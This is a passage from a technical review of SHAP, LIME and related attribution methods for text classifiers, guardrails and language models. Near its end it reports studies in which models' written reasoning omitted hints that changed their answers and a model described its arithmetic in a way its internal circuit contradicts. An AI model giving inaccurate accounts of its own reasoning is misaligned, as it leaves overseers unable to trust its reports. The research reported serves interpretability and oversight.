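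For one demonstration, the team collected LIME's top ten tokens from each of 20 summaries and counted how often each token appeared. The most frequent tokens included underscores, numbers and the words "no", "and" and "Your". Medical terms such as "pain", "blood" and "cystoscopy" (an examination of the bladder with a camera) became prominent only after the team filtered out those tokens.

The count shows that function words often displace medical terms from LIME's top ten, but not how much higher they scored. It is also skewed towards common words, since "and" occurs in almost every summary and "cystoscopy" in only some. The count doesn't show that LIME was wrong about the classifier, either. "No" matters in a phrase such as "no fever", and a model trained on so few summaries could easily have learned accidental patterns in their formatting. Masking the underscores and running the classifier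 again would have tested this.

The same classifier seems to have relied on only a few words per note. When Miok and colleagues deleted LIME's top tokens one by one from 20 summaries, the first one or two deletions usually reduced the classifier's confidence sharply, and those after the third or fourth changed it little. Random deletions reduced confidence more gradually. This is evidence, though from a small sample, that the signal in a long note can be concentrated in a few words and that the lower entries in a list of ten words may mean very little.

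The last demonstration shows that masking words can produce text that is no longer language. Miok and colleagues invented a short note about a woman with diabetes, chronic kidney disease and chest pain, and had LIME make 500 copies with random words missing. The classifier gave 86 of them (17.2%) a long-stay probability above 0.75. One copy, scored at 0.778, contained the fragments "with type diabetes, chronic disease. presented with pain".

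This example shows the kind of text a classifier is given during an explanation, but it doesn't measure how much worse the explanation becomes. The paper doesn't report the probability for the intact note, so there is no baseline for the 17.2%. The note is also unusual for this classifier, which was trained on data from kidney-stone patients, because it describes a suspected heart attack. The broken copy still mentions diabetes, chronic disease and pain, from which a person might also guess a long stay.

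Miok and colleagues also make complaints that they argue for but don't measure. They say that word scores break up terms such as "chronic kidney disease", which is true by construction, but they don't compare word scores with phrase scores. They also say that LIME's explanations vary from run to run, but their demonstration shows this only "indirectly" because they report no repeated runs on the same note. The Partition explainer would give the same map every time, though it shares the problem of broken text.

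Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020), in *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, measured that problem more directly. They took 10,000 Wikipedia passages and removed either one random sentence or as many random words as the sentence contained. They compared BERT's internal representations of the altered and original passages. The distance between the two sets of representations was 8.6 after removing words and 4.1 after removing sentences.

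They also trained simple classifiers to detect from these representations whether a text was intact. For most language models, the classifiers could often detect that five single words were missing but had little success detecting a missing whole sentence. With RoBERTa, they could still detect a missing sentence, though less reliably than missing words, so hiding whole sentences reduces the problem for this model but doesn't remove it.

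Long texts complicate deletion tests too. *ICE* (2026) compares deleting words with replacing them with text retrieved from elsewhere, and measures faithfulness by a "win rate". On long film reviews, explanations of the language model Llama 3.2 had a win rate of 71.3% with deletion and 91.8% with replacement, probably because deleting most of a long review leaves badly damaged text. On short texts, deletion usually gave the higher rates. The explanations came from attention and gradients, but the same tests would apply to SHAP.

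### Whole sentences as players

To score sentences, an analyst keeps the Shapley formula but makes N the set of sentences and v(S) the model's output when only the sentences in S are visible. If the 400-token note has eight sentences, there are 256 subsets, so 500 model calls are more than enough to compute exact Shapley values.

The same method works with phrases. Suppose a classifier predicts short hospital stays, and the phrase "left against medical advice" raises the log-odds by 1.2, but only if all four words are visible. Each word then has a Shapley value of 0.3, which is easy to overlook in a long note. If SHAP masks the four words together, the phrase gets 1.2, and a reader can see that the patient's early departure affected the prediction.

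But the reader no longer knows which part of the phrase mattered. If the classifier reacted to "against" wherever it occurred, the phrase would also get 1.2. Such a classifier would make mistakes on notes about a patient who fell against a door. Word scores would reveal this weakness by giving 1.2 to "against" and 0 to the other three words.

How the text is divided into units also changes the scores. Here is what "left" receives under different divisions in the earlier classifier that needs all four words.

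| Units | Score of the unit with "left" | Scores of the other units |
|---|---|---|
| Four single words | 0.3 | 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 |
| "left", "against", "medical advice" | 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| "left", "against medical advice" | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The whole phrase | 1.2 | none |

The classifier is the same in every row, but the score for "left" doubles from the first row to the third because fewer units share the credit.

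Adding up word scores afterwards doesn't always give the phrase score either. Suppose the note also contains "eloped", a hospital term for a patient leaving without telling the staff, and that either "eloped" or the complete phrase is enough to add the 1.2. With single words as players, the phrase gets credit only when "eloped" comes last of the five words, which happens in a fifth of the orders. The phrase's four words therefore get 0.06 each, or 0.24 together, and "eloped" gets 0.96. With the phrase as one player, the phrase and "eloped" get 0.6 each.

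Users who want scores for both phrases and words can give SHAP's Partition explainer their own tree, in which the words of a phrase join first. With enough model calls, the phrase then gets its score of 0.6, and its words get 0.15 each. Interaction scores can also help, but they add numbers to a map that already has too many.

### What sentence scores improved

Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) made an early comparison of token and sentence scores in *More Than Words*. They used BERT, RoBERTa and smaller versions of both on film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles. The models had to classify the Wikipedia articles as promotional or neutral.

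The researchers first trained each model twice from different random starting points and checked whether SHAP ranked the same parts of a text in the top quarter both times. For BERT on film reviews, the top sentences were identical in 53% of the reviews, while the top tokens were never identical. This is partly because an average review has 10 sentences and 232 words, so only two or three sentences have to match, compared with nearly 60 tokens. By the researchers' measure of partial overlap, agreement was higher for sentences in 8 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. It was higher for tokens in the other four, which were all four models on the Wikipedia articles.

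Another test compared each trained model with a copy whose upper layers had random weights. Explanations of the two should differ, because the copy has lost what those layers learned. Sentence scores differed more than token scores in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The exceptions were RoBERTa on film reviews and on medical abstracts.

Sentences had their clearest advantage when the team explained the same prediction ten times. Typical overlap between runs was 12 to 67 percentage points higher for sentences than for tokens in all 12 combinations. Most of this advantage disappeared when the team added up token scores by sentence, so it came from scoring fewer units rather than from displaying sentences. The team allowed more than 2,000 samples per text, enough to cover all 1,024 subsets of a 10-sentence review.

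Zafar and colleagues also paid online workers to label texts. One group saw no highlighting, another saw the most important tokens highlighted, and a third saw the most important sentences highlighted. In both cases, the highlighting covered 10% of the text.

| Highlighting | Accuracy, film reviews | Accuracy, Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Tokens | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Sentences | 0.84 | 0.65 |

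The paper describes sentence explanations as significantly more effective than token explanations, but its tests don't support this for accuracy. The p-values for that comparison were 0.03 for film reviews and 0.10 for Wikipedia articles, both above the researchers' threshold of 0.017. Each worker labelled 50 texts, so the groups had only 12 to 15 people, and the tests treated every label as independent. On the film reviews, people did best without any explanation. On the Wikipedia articles, workers were about a third faster with sentence explanations than with token explanations, although times varied widely from person to person.

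Sentence scores did worse than token scores in a deletion test, in which the researchers removed the top-ranked parts of a text until the model changed its prediction. For BERT on film reviews, they had to remove 15% of the text when removing tokens and 61% when removing whole sentences. For RoBERTa, the figures were 28% and 63%. Deleting a sentence also deletes its neutral words, which puts sentences at a disadvantage. According to Zafar and colleagues, sentences also did worse because important words were scattered over the whole review, so almost every sentence contained some of the evidence.

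Experts still seem to prefer sentences to single words. In *CHiRPE*, Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) used BERT models to estimate the risk of psychosis from interviews and had 28 clinical experts rate different displays of SHAP scores from 1 to 5. For interpretability, bar charts of single words averaged 2.18 and coloured tokens 2.50. Showing the sentence with the highest average SHAP score for "at risk" averaged 4.25, and a chart of symptoms with a written summary averaged 4.32.

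These ratings measure how readable the displays were. Fong and colleagues did not test whether the displays were faithful or led to better decisions. The classifier read a language model's summary of the interview, so the sentences a clinician sees are not the patient's own words. Another language model wrote the summaries that accompanied the charts, and it could add context that had no SHAP score.

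The best unit to score depends on the text and the question. Rychener and colleagues suggest words for tweets and paragraphs for very long documents whose sentences depend on one another. They note that the word "worst" in a negative film review is quick to grasp, but a reader needs the whole sentence to learn that it describes the villain and not the screenplay. Another option is to find the important sentences first and then score the words inside them. This saves model calls, but scoring the words still produces broken text.

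### "Interest" and "rate"

In *C-SHAP*, Menzio, Fersini and Paris (2025) joined only words that form a financial term. Starting from a public glossary, they made a list of 492 terms and changed SHAP so that it always masks the words of a term together. The full version of the method also joins these words first in the tree. They applied the method to FinBERT, a BERT model for financial text, which rated sentences from the US Federal Reserve as positive, negative or neutral.

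One sentence attributes the dollar's strength partly to "widening interest rate differentials" between the United States and Japan. FinBERT gave the sentence an 83% probability of being positive. Ordinary SHAP gave the two words of "interest rate" scores with opposite signs, 0.024 for "interest" and −0.006 for "rate". C-SHAP gave each word 0.012.

The new scores look more sensible, but the two words get equal scores because the method always hides them together. The equal scores are therefore not evidence that FinBERT gives the words equal weight. The change also affected words outside the term. With the same classifier and sentence, the score for "widening" rose from 0.052 to 0.076, and the score for "differentials" fell from 0.067 to 0.018.

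A longer unit might have suited this sentence better. The ordinary SHAP scores for the four words of "widening interest rate differentials" add up to 0.136, more than the score of any single word except "strength" (0.202). The glossary joined only "interest" and "rate", so a reader of the C-SHAP map still has to put the economic argument together from separate scores.

Three finance experts compared the methods on 75 sentences about interest rates and the dollar. They found no difference in 16. In 54 of the other 59, at least two of the three preferred C-SHAP. However, they were told to check whether "interest" and "rate" had scores of the same sign and size, which C-SHAP is designed to produce. The result shows that C-SHAP's explanations matched the experts' expectations, but Menzio and colleagues report no deletion test, so it doesn't show that those explanations described FinBERT better.

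### Passages marked by law students

*Rule of Thumb* compares explanations with human judgement on much longer texts. Its RoBERTa classifier predicts whether an Indian court accepted or rejected an appeal. Law students had marked the passages they considered responsible for each judgment. The researchers generated explanations for 101 cases and checked whether the marked passages scored higher than the rest.

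Unlike SHAP, the method that gives the paper its name fits one simple model to the classifier's predictions on many cases. It randomly leaves out tokens during training. A token scores highly if its presence in the text helps predict the classifier's decision. The researchers measured agreement with the students using AUROC, here the chance that a marked passage outscores an unmarked one, and gave longer passages more weight.

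| Method | Agreement with the students' marks |
|---|---|
| *Rule of Thumb* | 0.77 |
| SHAP | 0.74 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.65 |
| LIME | 0.62 |
| Random scores | 0.47 |

The paper gives no margin of error for the 0.03 difference between the top two. The difference was 0.01 on a related measure that depends more on how much text the students marked. SHAP's result is good for a method limited to 500 calls per judgment, and the length of the passages may have helped. Each was at least 75 characters long, or roughly a dozen words, so it mattered little if SHAP left neighbouring words in one group.

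The methods differed much more in speed. Without a graphics processor, a SHAP explanation took 22 minutes on average. The rival method took 19 minutes to fit and then less than a tenth of a millisecond for each further case.

Agreement with the students measures plausibility. The students marked passages to explain the court's decision, without reference to the classifier. If RoBERTa had learned to recognise a stock phrase that judges use when rejecting appeals, a faithful explanation would highlight that phrase and lose points for missing the legal reasoning. An explainer that highlighted anything resembling a legal argument would score well even if RoBERTa had not used those passages. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that "quality" here means only agreement with law students.

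The researchers left out every case that RoBERTa had predicted wrongly, so the students and the classifier had reached the same verdict in the remaining cases, though possibly for different reasons. To check, one could mask the students' passages in one copy of a judgment and an equal amount of SHAP's top-ranked text in another, then compare how much RoBERTa's prediction changes.

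## From small classifiers to large language models

Companies that run chatbots can put a small text classifier in front of the language model to catch dangerous requests. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* describes one such filter, LEG. Md Asiful Islam and Mihai Surdeanu built it on DeBERTa, a relative of RoBERTa. LEG labels each prompt safe or unsafe and marks the words that make it unsafe, so those words can be compared directly with SHAP's explanations.

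### A guardrail that learns to mark words

LEG has two output layers on one shared network, one that classifies the whole prompt and one that labels each token. To get marked words for training the token layer, Islam and Surdeanu asked the language model GPT-4o-mini about each prompt twice, once why the prompt was safe and once why it was unsafe. If the model gave the right verdict both times despite the leading question, they kept the words that appeared in both answers. For "Tell me how to hack into an account and steal personal data", these were "hack" and "steal personal data".

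For the SHAP comparison, they trained an ordinary prompt classifier on the same base model, without word labels. They counted a word as unsafe if its SHAP score exceeded a threshold tuned on separate data. The table shows F1 scores, in percent, for marking unsafe words with the larger models. It also includes a classifier trained only to label words.

| Dataset | LEG | Word classifier alone | SHAP | LIME |
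|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 79.6 | 69.5 | 45.9 | 31.7 |
| WildGuardMix | 75.8 | 70.4 | 39.9 | 33.4 |
| ToxicChat | 66.0 | 45.5 | 21.5 | 17.7 |

The correct answers in this test came from the same GPT-4o-mini procedure as LEG's training labels. LEG was therefore trained to reproduce this kind of answer, while SHAP had only a threshold to adjust. The word classifier scored 24 to 30 points higher than SHAP, even though it does not classify whole prompts and so has no prompt verdict to explain. A high score in this table is therefore not evidence that the marked words caused a verdict.

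Using one threshold for all prompts also puts SHAP at a disadvantage, because scores shrink as more words share the credit. A threshold that works for a short prompt can exclude every word in a long one.

Islam and Surdeanu tested whether LEG's verdicts depend on the words it marks. On AEGIS2.0, masking the top marked word lowered the F1 score for classifying prompts from 87.8 to 66.1, and masking the top three lowered it to 37.8. On WildGuardMix, which includes subtler violations, masking three words lowered it only from 88.0 to 77.7. They did not mask random words or SHAP's top words for comparison, so the test doesn't show which method is more faithful.

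*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) also describes a network trained to mark words, using BERT's attention weights as input. The network learned from marked words in two tasks and was tested on a third. On hateful and offensive posts, it reached an F1 score of 0.473 against human markings, compared with 0.396 for the best of 13 other methods. Mihaila considers agreement with people a better standard than deletion tests, which feed the model unnatural text. But he trained and tested the network only on texts that BERT had classified correctly. When a filter misclassifies a harmless prompt and blocks it, the words responsible may be ones no person would mark.

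### Which number to explain

Unlike a guardrail, which returns one probability, a chatbot returns text. Christoph Molnar, who has written textbooks on interpretable machine learning, points out in *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* that a language model is still a classifier, because at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which may contain 200,000 tokens. In his example, one model's most likely next token after the prompt "Is this the Krusty Krab?" is "No", with a probability of about 36%. SHAP can divide the logarithm of that probability among the prompt's eight tokens.

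This works well if the first token settles the answer, as "No" does here. If the answer begins with "The", explaining that token says almost nothing about the content. The analyst can then explain the probability of the complete answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. In logarithms, the product becomes a sum:

log P(answer) = Σ over t of log P(token t | prompt and earlier answer tokens)

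Shapley values are additive, so a prompt token's score for the whole answer is the sum of its scores for the individual answer tokens. With a prompt of eight tokens and an answer of six, there are 48 scores, which add up to eight totals, one for each prompt token. The answer must stay fixed throughout, so when explaining a later answer token, the analyst hides parts of the prompt but keeps the earlier answer tokens visible.

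Many commercial models don't provide these probabilities. Analysts can instead have the model answer each shortened prompt and measure how similar the new answer is to the original. What counts as a change then depends on the similarity measure. Suppose the original answer is "take ibuprofen" and the answer to a shortened prompt is "do not take ibuprofen". If all words count equally, the cosine similarity is 2/(√2 × √4), or about 0.71, although the advice is now the opposite. An answer that recommends the same drug under another name and shares no words with the original has a similarity of 0.

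The number can also measure performance over many questions. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) treats adjectives in a prompt as players and uses the model's accuracy as the payoff. The scores show which adjectives help on a set of questions, but not why the model gave a particular answer.

### Hiding part of a prompt

When SHAP hides a word from an ordinary classifier, the task stays the same, but the word it hides from a prompt may be the instruction. Without "translate", a model may answer a question it should have translated, so the score for "translate" reflects a change of task.

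Analysts can delete words, replace them, or hide several together. Molnar gives an example of replacing a place name with other place names. The sentence stays natural, but the analysis then measures what the name contributes compared with other place names, rather than what it contributes on its own.

Larger units also require less computation. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) uses as players the documents that a search system supplies to the model along with the question, and gives each document a score for each token of the answer. Five documents have only 32 combinations, and removing one leaves the instruction and the other documents intact.

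### TokenSHAP

Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, use similarity between answers, so their method works with any model that returns text. It has five steps:

1. Split the prompt into tokens or words, and record the model's answer to the full prompt.
2. Make one shortened prompt for each token by deleting that token, and add a random sample of other combinations.
3. Run the model on each shortened prompt, and calculate how similar its answer is to the original, using TF-IDF to weight the words.
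4. For each token, subtract the average similarity for prompts without it from the average for prompts with it.
5. Normalise the scores so that they are comparable between prompts.

Despite the name, step 4 produces what game theorists call Banzhaf values, not Shapley values, because it counts each combination equally. Shapley's formula instead gives the same total weight to each size of combination. This difference remains even if the sample includes every combination.

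Suppose a model gives its original diagnosis only if the prompt contains "rash" and at least one of "fever" and "chills", so the similarity is 1 for those prompts and 0 for all others. The Shapley values are 0.67 for "rash" and 0.17 each for "fever" and "chills". TokenSHAP's averages are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25, which sum to 1.25. Dividing by the sum gives 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, so normalising doesn't recover the Shapley values.

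Before normalisation, averages over all combinations keep the symmetry, null player and additivity properties but lose efficiency, which is why the scores in the example add up to more than the total to be shared.

Using few combinations causes further problems. Suppose a prompt has four words, deleting "Paris" lowers the similarity to 0.2, and deleting any other word leaves it at 1. If the method uses only these four shortened prompts, "Paris" scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Each other word scores (0.2 + 1 + 1)/3 − 1, or about −0.27, although deleting it changed nothing. These are leave-one-out scores measured against their own average, so they always sum to zero, and words with no effect get negative scores.

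In the published pseudocode, the number of combinations can't exceed the number of tokens, which would rule out any random sample. This is probably a misprint, since Horovicz and Goldshmidt also report results for larger samples. They found that random combinations improved the scores only when the sample covered at least 40% of all combinations, which takes about 400 answers for a prompt of 10 tokens and about 420,000 for one of 20.

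The main test of TokenSHAP was whether random words inserted into prompts scored lower than the original words. The average difference was 0.033 for TokenSHAP and 0.019 when the language model Llama 3 rated the words itself. Random scores produced a difference of 0.017, although they should produce none on average. About half of TokenSHAP's difference could therefore be noise. The abstract also reports better agreement with human judgement, but neither of the paper's two experiments includes human ratings.

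### llmSHAP

A chatbot can give different answers to the same prompt because it draws each token at random from its probabilities. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines how this randomness affects Shapley values. In its example, the prompt lists a patient's symptoms and asks for the likely disease. Each whole symptom is a player, and the rest of the prompt stays in place. For each combination of symptoms, the method gets an answer from the model, converts it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the answer to the prompt containing all the symptoms. It then applies Shapley's formula.

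Random answers can break efficiency. With two symptoms, A and B, the output for A alone adds half its value to A's score and subtracts half from B's, so it should cancel out of the total. But if the model's answer has a similarity of 0.6 when used for A's score and 0.8 when used for B's, the output adds 0.3 and subtracts 0.4, and the scores sum to 0.1 less than they should.

Naudot and colleagues compare four variants. The first runs the model again each time a combination of symptoms comes up. The second stores the output for each combination and reuses it. The third uses a sliding window to hide only symptoms that are close together in the list, and the fourth, leave-one-out, hides one symptom at a time.

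| Variant | Calls for 10 symptoms | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answer each time | 10,240 | no | yes | yes |
| Stored answers | 1,024 | yes | yes | yes |
| Window of three | about 64 | no | no | yes |
| Leave-one-out | 11 | no | yes | yes |

The two "yes" entries in the top row hold only if the measured outputs happen to match. When answers vary at random, a symptom that has no effect on the model will rarely score exactly zero. With enough repeated answers, the average scores approach the Shapley values of the model's average behaviour, and the properties hold approximately.

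Storing the model's answers restores the properties exactly, but only for that one set of random answers. A second run could produce different scores that satisfy the properties just as well. Naudot and colleagues warn that storing answers can make the model look less random than it is.

The sliding window saves the most calls relative to what it can still detect, but it misses redundancy between distant parts of a prompt. If either of two symptoms is enough for the diagnosis and they never fall in the same window, one is always visible while the other is hidden. Both then score 0, as they would with leave-one-out. The window also treats positions unequally. In the paper's example with four players, two are interchangeable, but its algorithm gives them 1 and 0.75. (The paper prints 1/2 and 1/4, which don't follow from the algorithm, but the conclusion is the same.)

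In a test with GPT-4.1 mini on 4 to 10 symptoms, the variant that reuses stored answers agreed most consistently with the reference variant, while leave-one-out's agreement fluctuated. The reference variant queries the model again each time, so its results are random and even a perfect method would not match them fully.

The main obstacle is still the amount of computation required. Twenty symptoms would require more than a million stored answers, and each call takes more computation when the model reasons at length before answering. In the audit of decision models with planted code words, explaining a general-purpose model took minutes instead of seconds once it had to write out its answers.

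### What a score lets the user infer

Molnar defends input attribution on practical grounds. He thinks research on the internal workings of language models has so far delivered little, especially for people who use them. Shapley values require no access to the internals and show how each part of the input affected the output, which users want to know. His argument supports the method's feasibility but doesn't establish that people learn much from the result. Students who saw SHAP maps of text detectors improved their predictions only slightly.

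The most general objection comes from Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), who prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that using SHAP or Integrated Gradients to answer some questions about how a model would react to a changed input can be no better than guessing.

Suppose a bank's model uses only income, gives an applicant a score of 0.6, and gives an average score of 0.4 over the baseline data. By efficiency, the SHAP value of income must be 0.2. The applicant can't tell from this value whether earning slightly more would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged, because the average of 0.4 also depends on the model's scores for people with very different incomes.

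The theorem extends this to any number of inputs and covers every attribution method that satisfies efficiency and a weak form of additivity. For any two ways a model might behave near the given input, there are two models, one behaving each way, that have the same attribution for the feature in question. In the worst case, a test based on the attribution alone therefore has a true positive rate no higher than its false positive rate.

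The proof assumes continuous inputs, although Bilodeau and colleagues state that it can be adapted to discrete inputs with more than a few values. It also assumes that the user knows so little about the model in advance that it could be almost any function made of straight pieces. Neural networks are flexible enough to meet this condition, but for linear models the attributions do reveal the model's behaviour.

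The theorem doesn't transfer directly to text, because SHAP treats each word as either visible or hidden, but a similar argument applies. SHAP with mask tokens runs the classifier only on texts made up of the original words and mask tokens. Two classifiers could agree on all of those texts, and so have identical SHAP scores, but react in opposite ways when someone replaces "terrible" with "dreadful". The scores can be ambiguous even for deletion. With two planted triggers, they didn't show whether deleting one word would change the output.

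Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, since a worst-case theorem might not matter for real networks. They trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, then used attributions to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but all methods were close to random guessing on images.

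These tests changed a feature by up to 10% of its range, such as by making a pixel slightly brighter, which favours methods that measure only the effects of small changes. SHAP compares the presence of a feature with its absence, which is closer to what people ask about words. The evidence from text is also more favourable to SHAP. In the tests of hate-speech classifiers, high SHAP scores for "Muslims" correctly identified models that flagged harmless sentences about Muslims. Moderate scores did not show which models would do so, which is the kind of ambiguity the theorem describes.

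If a word's exact Shapley value is positive, revealing that word must raise the output for at least one combination of the other words, because the value is an average of the changes in output across combinations. *Shapley in Context* (2026) relies on related principles when it recommends Shapley values with a fixed baseline for financial text. It argues that they respect the direction in which evidence should move a prediction, but lists the amount of computation they require as a limitation.

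For other questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly on many changed inputs. In their example, it takes roughly 20,000 runs to find out with over 90% sensitivity whether small changes to ten pixels noticeably affect the output. Text is often easier to test, because the user can see the effect of deleting a word by running the model once without it.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the theorem unsurprising, because nobody should expect a sum of separate scores to describe a highly complex model. It proves that separate scores also fail for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead, much as sentence scores do for long documents. This agrees with the earlier proof that transformers can't behave like a sum of word weights, but it leaves open which words belong in a group.

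### An irrelevant feature with the highest score

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) argue in *Explainability is NOT a Game* that even exact Shapley values can rank features in the wrong order. To define the right order, they look for the smallest sets of features that guarantee a prediction whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set and irrelevant otherwise.

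Their example amounts to an alarm with four switches that sounds if switch 1 is off and exactly one of the other three is on. When all four are off, the alarm is silent. Switch 1 is irrelevant here because changing it makes no difference while the others stay off, but turning on any one of the others would set off the alarm. Yet the Shapley value is 0.172 for switch 1 and −0.120 for each of the others, so the irrelevant switch has the largest score in absolute terms.

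The reason is that SHAP also includes situations in which the other switches are unknown. The alarm sounds in 3 of the 16 possible settings, and switch 1 is off in all 3. Since switch 1 is off in only 8 settings, learning that it is off doubles the chance of an alarm from 3/16 to 3/8. Switch 1 therefore affects the alarm in general, though it has no effect in the situation being explained.

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant rules for four such switches. In 61.7% of the rules, an irrelevant switch outscored a relevant one in at least one setting, but this happened in about 10% of all combinations of a rule and a setting. An irrelevant switch had the highest score in only 0.16% of combinations.

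These counts assume that every setting is equally likely. SHAP for text doesn't assume this, because it replaces missing words with a placeholder, but the problem remains. If hiding a switch means turning it on, switch 1 in the example scores 0.25 and the other three score −0.083 each.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds to the objection that trained text classifiers are nothing like random rules for four switches. It argues that there are so many counterexamples that the problem will arise for many classifiers. This shows that the problem can occur, but not how often it occurs in a fine-tuned RoBERTa.

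Another reply is that the two sides are asking different questions. According to *Null importance* (2026), the meaning of a Shapley value of zero depends entirely on the payoff the analyst chooses to divide. The critics now largely agree. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva blame SHAP's choice of payoff and keep Shapley's formula.

They illustrate the flaw with a model that has two features. If feature 1 is on, the output is always 1. If it is off, the output is 1.5 or −0.5, depending on feature 2. When both are on, feature 1 guarantees the output, but its SHAP score is 0 and feature 2's is 0.25. In their corrected version, a set of features has a value of 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. Feature 1 then scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0.

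The correction would be hard to apply to text. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) acknowledges that the new payoffs are at least as hard to compute as the old ones. A set of words would guarantee a review's label only if the label stayed the same however the other words changed. Since a few new words can reverse the meaning of almost any review, the guarantee would often require most of the text, and the corrected scores could be as diffuse as the ones they replace. Checking only a sample of changes would be practical but would not guarantee the label.

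### Reasons in the model's own words

All these scores belong to words or phrases in the input. When no single word accounts for the label, a language model can instead generate a written reason, such as "the comment praises the group sarcastically". Such a reason can describe tone, an implied insult or a connection between two paragraphs, none of which a colour map can show.

According to Islam and Surdeanu, the guardrail GuardReasoner already writes out reasoning steps and another, ShieldLM, explains its verdicts in sentences, but neither comes with a guarantee that the text is faithful. A written reason is another output of the model, and training can make it convincing without making it an accurate account of how the model reached its verdict.

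Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues (2025) tested models' accounts of their own reasoning in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, and selected the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

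A hint is a cue in a known place, so hiding it and running the model again shows its effect. An attribution method that hides parts of the prompt should therefore do well where the written reasons did badly. A written reason about style is harder to check. To test whether sarcasm caused a verdict, a researcher must rewrite the comment without the sarcasm while changing as little else as possible. If the verdict stays the same, the reason was probably wrong, but a different verdict may be due to something else that changed in the rewriting.

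Naudot and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by treating the model's reasoning steps as players and scoring each step's effect on the final answer. This could reveal steps that have no influence, but not influences that the model never wrote down.

### Features inside the model

Researchers can also look for the missing reason in the model's internal activity. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic broke down the activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They then traced the chains of influence between features that lead to an answer, which are called circuits.

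In one example, the researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model output "Austin", and the circuit ran from features for Dallas through features for Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model output "Sacramento". The word "Texas" doesn't occur in the prompt, so a SHAP map could credit "Dallas" and "capital" but could not show the intermediate step through Texas.

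The same research also compared the model's written explanation of its arithmetic with its internal circuit. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the method taught in school, carrying the 1. The circuit instead showed two parallel paths, one estimating the sum and the other working out its last digit.

Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The circuits come from a simplified replacement model that reproduces the original model's activity imperfectly, and they don't explain how the original computes its attention patterns. People also have to interpret the features, and a plausible name can be wrong.

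When a classifier relies on style, researchers could use its internal features to test explanations that they can't test with word scores. If they suspect that a detector flags Wikipedia introductions for sounding formal, they could look for a feature that responds to formal writing, suppress it, and see whether the false alarms disappear. This requires access to the detector's internal activity, which its developers have but people accused on the basis of its results usually lack.
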